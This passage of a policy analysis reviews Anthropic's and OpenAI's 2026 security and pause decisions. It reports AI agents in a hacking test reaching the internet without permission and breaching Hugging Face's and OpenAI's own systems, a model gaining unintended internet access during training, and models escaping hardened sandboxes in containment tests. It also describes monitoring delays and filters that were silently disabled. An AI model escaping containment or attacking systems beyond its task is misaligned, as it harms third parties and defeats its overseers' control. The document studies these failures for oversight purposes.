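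By August, Anthropic's models were closer to the threshold. In one test, the company asked them to find the underlying causes of research problems that its staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could reliably handle. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. It concluded that no model had reached that point and that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. It also did not declare that its models could replace the experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons, as Webull reported, and rated that risk as low but substantially uncertain.

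By its own account, then, Anthropic had reached neither of the thresholds for which it recommends SL4. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development overall.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report, Anthropic still places model theft by sophisticated insiders, or by states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of ASL-3 security. It says no frontier developer can currently stop such states.

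The report lists ten controls, several of which date from the ASL-3 launch in 2025. Others restrict where in the cloud staff can store weights, or make people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so readers can't tell whether the caveats apply to a minor control or to the limit on outgoing data.

Anthropic expects the pressure to grow. New data centres, run by providers with uneven security, give attackers more targets. Models are improving faster than defences. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse its models or copy them through distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

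According to the report, Anthropic's ASL-3 filters blocked nothing on its outside contractors' platforms for the first eleven months after the company introduced them. The setting that turned the filters off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. This was a failure of filters, not of weight security, but it shows the risk of relying on a company to maintain its own protections, since Anthropic can fall short of an ASL-3 promise for most of a year without noticing.

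### Does the argument hold for theft?

Anthropic's argument depends on the assumption that a company that keeps training stays ahead of less careful rivals. The argument is weaker for theft than for misuse, because Anthropic can refuse to serve a dangerous customer, but a less careful rival that steals the model reaches the same capabilities sooner than it would have without Anthropic. This is the best reason to secure a model before training it, even if no other company does.

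But a halt also uses up the lead. Suppose a developer is L months ahead, and the chance that its closest rival steals its next model is p. A theft would wipe out the lead, so without a halt the developer can expect to keep (1 − p) × L months of it. If it first stops for H months to improve security, and this lowers the chance of theft to q, it can expect to keep (1 − q) × (L − H) months. The halt therefore increases the expected lead if H is less than L × (p − q) / (1 − q).

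If a developer has a twelve-month lead and a halt lowers the chance of theft from 60% to 20%, the developer gains from any halt shorter than six months. With a six-month lead, the limit is three months. Even if theft were otherwise certain and the new security perfect, the developer would not gain from a halt longer than its lead. By this measure, a halt of several years to reach SL4 or SL5 makes no sense for a company that is months ahead, and Karnofsky's conclusion holds. But a halt of a few weeks or months may well be worthwhile for measures that a company can finish in that time, and Anthropic gave up its commitment to those halts too.

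The calculation leaves out several factors. A halt protects only models that don't exist yet, so a thief could still take existing ones unless the company moved them to safer storage. A thief also needs computing power and skilled staff to use a stolen model, so one theft may not close the whole gap. Finally, the calculation counts only the lead. People who think the whole field is moving too fast would count a slower frontier as a benefit of the halt, while those mainly worried about terrorists would care less about which company is ahead than about whether the weights end up online.

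Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, which limits what secrecy can protect. If a company stops training for a year at a level that open models will reach in six months, it spends the second half of that year protecting abilities that anyone can download. The shorter this gap is, the less time a company can justify halting in order to keep a model secret. According to ai.rud.is, the open model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, but the site presents this as an opinion and gives no test results.

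Competitors can also narrow the lead through distillation, training their own models on another model's outputs, which better weight security doesn't prevent. Anthropic describes its defences against distillation as "not yet highly robust", and in July 2026 they covered only one model, Fable 5. The case for securing weights first is therefore stronger for a model like Model 2, which outsiders can't query, than for one already on sale.

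The choice therefore depends on how far ahead the developer is of the rivals most able to steal and use its models, how likely they are to succeed, and how much safer a halt of a given length would make the weights. It also depends on whether other companies or governments would respond to a halt by slowing down or speeding up. Public estimates of the lead are rough but point to months, which counts against any halt lasting years. Whether a shorter halt is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of theft, which outsiders can hardly estimate while the caveats on Anthropic's controls remain secret. A reviewer with the unredacted report could estimate it better, but the Trust, which has had the power to request such a review since April, did not request one for the August report.

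## OpenAI pauses work until its research systems are secured, July to November 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its research several times until it had secured the systems they ran on. By then Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, so these stoppages are the main test of whether a leading developer will interrupt training over security. One trigger was the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at which the company had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable security. But OpenAI mostly stopped work in which a model could run code or reach a network, and resumed it behind stronger barriers. It did this mainly to keep its own models from escaping, and only secondarily to keep out thieves.

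| When | What OpenAI stopped | What allowed the work to resume |
|---|---|---|
| From July 20 | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | A check of each workload under new controls |
| From July 23 | All work on the research model behind the Hugging Face incident and its relatives | A restricted environment, monitoring and review for each workload |
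| From August 7 | Work on Astra, the next major model, that fell short of new security requirements | Moving the work to systems that met them |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements for its training environment |
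| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | An investigation, and new blocks in two independent layers |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used a set of tests called ExploitGym and weakened the models' refusals. According to its technical report on the incident, agents reached the internet from July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, looking for material that would help them pass the tests. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with stronger safeguards, also took part.

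OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that an intruder had administrator rights over an internal service and took the service offline. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, one day before the agents in the Hugging Face case got onto the internet. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

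OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests on July 20. It shut down ExploitGym and initially blocked all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. The wider pause did not cover research that needed neither code execution nor internet tools. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. It gave no figure for the slowdown, but in its public disclosure of July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the strict controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

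The company placed much stricter limits on the research model itself. By July 23, it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped training and inference (running the model) for the research model and everything derived from it. Staff moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their old locations and began changing the encryption keys. On July 29, they found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where these models were running.

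Some AI safety experts thought OpenAI had already passed its own limit. Fortune (2026) reported on July 25 that a model counts as Critical at hacking if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's later technical report partly supports the experts. It says the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and records that they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. However, the agents relied partly on passwords that people had left exposed online, and many of them worked together, whereas OpenAI rates one model at a time.

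OpenAI never announced a Critical rating for the research model, but it came closest to a full halt with that model, stopping all its training and keeping its weights in restricted storage. OpenAI continued some training of Astra, which did receive a Critical rating.

### Astra may be Critical

On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It said that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. (A relative of Astra with different later training had broken into OpenAI's own systems on July 19, in a separate test.)

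The next day, OpenAI announced that it was pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It said the new measures were in place "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and described this as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework, although the framework uses the word "halt" rather than "slow".

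On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. Some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements, but a "significant number" of other workloads did not. Safety research was to move to the new systems first.

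OpenAI wrote that the engineering had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", again without a figure. It did give a figure for ongoing monitoring, which would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for this.

It is unclear how much the Critical threshold contributed to the two-week pause. OpenAI did not give a start date in August and later said only that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident, so it may have begun before anyone concluded that Astra might be Critical. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused aspects of development over safety concerns. Sam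 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a third reason, that capabilities might be outpacing "safety and alignment". Because these reasons overlap, nobody outside the company can tell whether the written clause would have led OpenAI to stop any work without the embarrassment of a real attack.

The largest run, which OpenAI had held back longest, restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also taken full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

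### Was this the halt OpenAI had promised?

Under the framework, a halt on development lasts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. In August, however, OpenAI stopped only the parts of Astra's development that did not comply and continued the rest.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence based on the wording. The halt applies to a model that *is* Critical, and until September 1 the company had said only that Astra might be. By that date it had written new security requirements, so it could argue that it had met the condition for ending a halt before the halt was due.

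This defence is weak because Astra was dangerous before OpenAI announced the result. In August, when OpenAI was still moving workloads to safer systems, Astra could probably already do most of what it could do on September 1. OpenAI seems to have accepted this reasoning, since it applied its strictest controls as soon as it thought Astra might be Critical. It is hard to see why a suspicion strong enough to require those controls wasn't strong enough to require the halt.

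Whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard depends on what a standard has to contain. On August 7, OpenAI listed types of control, such as isolated test environments and better encryption. On August 18, it said that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. One example was that a single break-in should not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access. Engineers can test that requirement, but OpenAI did not publish the full list, name the attackers the controls should defeat, or describe any of this as the Critical standard.

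On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", which is the test the framework sets. It promised more detail on its safety and security testing in the system card, the document it publishes when it launches a model. Readers of the August and September announcements could not compare Astra's protections with a published standard. OpenAI probably had an internal standard by the middle of August, but outsiders could not use it to catch a violation.

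A selective pause has two advantages over a complete halt. Safety research can continue, including the small experiments that were supposed to show whether OpenAI's largest run was safe. Every team also has a reason to move to a safer system quickly, because its own work stays paused until it does. The drawback is that compliance depends on many separate decisions about individual workloads. A journalist or employee could prove that OpenAI had broken a promise to halt completely by finding one training run, but under a selective pause they would also have to know which requirements applied to that run and whether it met them.

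### Protecting the weights and keeping the models in

Some of the measures OpenAI announced make it harder to copy or use the model weights, while others limit what a running model can access.

| Measures | Protection of the weights | Isolation of running models |
|---|---|---|
| July, for the research model | Locked-down and encrypted weights, restricted storage, new keys | All training and inference stopped |
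| August 7, for Astra and other highly capable models | Stronger weight protection and encryption | Isolated test environments, sandboxes, limits on network access and tools |
| August 18, for research systems | Nothing specific to weights, though fewer standing permissions and better logs would hinder a thief | Stronger sandboxes and network isolation, continual simulated attacks |

Weight protection was therefore part of the response from the start, and for the research model it was quite strict. But it does not explain which work OpenAI stopped. A stolen model is just as useful to the thief whether or not its training involved running code. A company worried mainly about theft would stop any training that made the weights more worth stealing, including pretraining, and would resume when the storage was secure. The two-week pause and the hold on the largest run both concerned reinforcement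 learning, and OpenAI announced no general pause in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, models take actions and may use tools, so it is where an escape is most likely. (Some pretraining may have stopped anyway, since OpenAI's strictest security rules covered all workloads involving Astra.)

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names two routes to severe harm that the company has to block during development as well as before release: malicious people might use the model, or the model might take unauthorised actions by itself. It doesn't list theft, which could count as part of the first route because a thief is a malicious user, but the safeguards OpenAI describes for that route are mostly refusals and classifiers. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests with jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that improvement would do little to stop someone with a stolen copy.

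This omission is serious for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. If the security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December are right, OpenAI resumed its largest training run and prepared Astra for release without security that could reliably stop a foreign intelligence agency from stealing the model. The Critical clause did not clearly forbid this, because OpenAI had never written down which thieves a Critical standard should stop.

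Better isolation still makes theft harder. During the July 19 break-in, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster and reached login tokens for the service where OpenAI keeps its secrets. They also created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A human intruder could have exploited these gaps, so OpenAI also protected against theft when it closed them. But this was a side benefit of work meant to prevent escape. OpenAI could finish that work in weeks, whereas protection against the most capable states may take years. A company is more likely to comply with a condition that delays it by a few weeks.

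The stoppages in July and August are therefore good evidence that a leading developer will interrupt training until its systems meet a security requirement, at least after a public failure. They offer little evidence that a clause about stolen weights can cause such an interruption, because OpenAI acted on a different condition, that its models should be contained and show enough signs of good behaviour. That condition was not in the framework in that form when the summer began.

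### How rivals and officials reacted

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the August slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic did not do the same. It said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page August report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which described the split as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. Anthropic's models had also breached real systems during tests, so the two companies drew different conclusions from similar events.

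Some politicians wanted more than voluntary pauses. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted on US Rep. Lieu's website, describes lawmakers increasing their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The name suggests that the bill's supporters were also thinking about stopping models rather than protecting them from theft.

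In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other developers, but that rivals might refuse. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays this from a Bloomberg report and adds that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supported voluntary pauses until the industry had shared safety benchmarks. The headline shows how little trust these statements had earned, although OpenAI had by then stopped some real work. The company had just launched Astra, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. This demand makes it more credible that the earlier delay was a sacrifice, and it shows how quickly commercial pressure returned.

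### The September halt

On September 20, a model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not intended. This was 23 days after the largest run had restarted under the new requirements, although OpenAI's published account does not link the event to that run. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

The halt was much broader than the one in August. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written digest of a report in The Verge, describes a halt to all training and evaluation of the top models, and to any inference in which those models used tools. Neither description includes less capable models or inference without tools.

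OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later account. The monitoring system had detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes after that. In August, OpenAI had said that its teams were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was a false alarm. If this alert was of that kind, as an alert about an unplanned connection to the internet surely should have been, they missed that target by about two hours.

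The company has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This removes most of the delay between deciding to stop and stopping, but it doesn't help if the people in charge take two hours to decide. The published timeline doesn't show which kind of delay caused the problem in September.

The August requirements also turned out not to be enough. OpenAI had judged its research systems secure enough to restart its largest run, and within a month a model found a gap in them. OpenAI certified the security itself, and its announcements mention no outside body that had to agree before training resumed. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had assessed how the models behaved in the Hugging Face incident, but that assessment did not certify the repaired systems. To its credit, OpenAI stopped far more work over a limited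 connection in September than it had over the suspicion that Astra was Critical.

It is less clear whether the framework required this halt. The framework does not list a model reaching the internet as a trigger, but it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise a Critical model's risk during development. The model's internet connection was evidence that the protections around OpenAI's most capable models were not yet sufficient. On that reading, OpenAI followed the framework more faithfully in September than in August, even though it had not announced a new capability finding.

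Before and after the restart, OpenAI added barriers and tested them. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Finding such gaps in a test is much better than finding them by accident, but the results also suggest that any claim to have contained a model this good at hacking is provisional. By November 18, OpenAI regarded training without an internet connection as the responsible way to develop frontier models. An offline environment is also harder for thieves to reach, and it removes one of the difficulties with meeting SL5 during training.

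OpenAI later said that the pause in training and evaluation had set it back competitively, but gave no figure. The two-week pause and the 11-day halt add up to only 25 days, and they did not stop the same work. Monitoring may slow research more. If a team has a fixed computing budget and monitoring adds 20% to the computing each run needs, the team can do only 1/1.2, or about 83%, as much monitored work as before. Losing a sixth of its capacity for 150 days is equivalent to stopping completely for 25 days, so on this rough estimate monitoring slows research as much every five months as both pauses did together. A company that wants to keep its pace would therefore gain more from weakening the monitoring than from avoiding another short halt.

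### Safety documentation as a condition for training

On September 28, during the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a new kind of condition, that developers explain in writing why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. Ideally, the explanation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

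Unlike a security condition, the Critical clause applies only after staff decide that a model has reached a dangerous level. For Astra, that took more than three weeks from the first suspicion to the formal finding. The proposed condition would apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run, so OpenAI would not have to settle how capable a model was before anyone had to show that the run was safe. If the rule had existed in August, the largest run would have needed a written case whether or not Astra was Critical.

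The proposal is weaker on theft. OpenAI grouped its initial guidelines under technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Weight security could fit under technical safeguards, but a safety case could cover escape thoroughly and barely cover theft by spies. The proposal is also limited to reinforcement learning, so a company could pretrain a much more capable model, and leave the weights poorly protected, before the requirement applied.

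OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous for AI as in older industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. An engineer can argue from long experience that a type of valve rarely fails, but nobody has comparable experience with a model more capable than any before it. The September escape came from systems that OpenAI had just finished strengthening.

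By November, OpenAI had put part of the idea into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short. These reviews are mainly a condition for using a model more widely. A training run that stays within the research stage can make a model far more capable without reaching the next review, so the September proposal to require documents before *continuing* a run matters more for security during training.

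The British government's AISI took a similar view in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026. It wrote that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development itself. It offered to help companies develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but said it was not trying to impose requirements. In autumn 2026, developers could therefore still decide what their safety cases had to prove and whether they had proved it.

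### The rewrite of the framework

OpenAI began to replace its rules in the same weeks it first had to apply them. On August 18, it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. In September, it was working on a framework to codify its safety documentation practices. The November document explains how OpenAI manages risk in practice, but it is not the promised new version of the Preparedness Framework.

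OpenAI has good reasons to rewrite the 2025 framework. The framework focuses on whether a model has reached a threshold, but OpenAI had not rated the research model Critical when it attacked Hugging Face. It also gives too little detail about training environments to address the events of that summer. But a company that rewrites a clause while it applies to its own model has an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI may decide that the rule should have required whatever the company did in August. If the new version permits work on a Critical model wherever that work meets internal requirements, it would formalize what OpenAI did with Astra and remove the promise of a complete halt.

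On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide rules in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis by the site ai-today.org, explains that one measure of progress would be how well a model predicts text, and that the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. It notes that OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass.

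OpenAI argues for shared rules because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, much as Anthropic had argued in February. OpenAI has some credibility on this point because it had just held back alone twice. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, and it launched Astra between them, so they are little evidence of how it would behave if a requirement took years to meet. OpenAI also chose monitoring for the first check, which leaves protection against theft until later. A developer could monitor everything its own model does and still lose the weights to someone who would run the model without monitoring.
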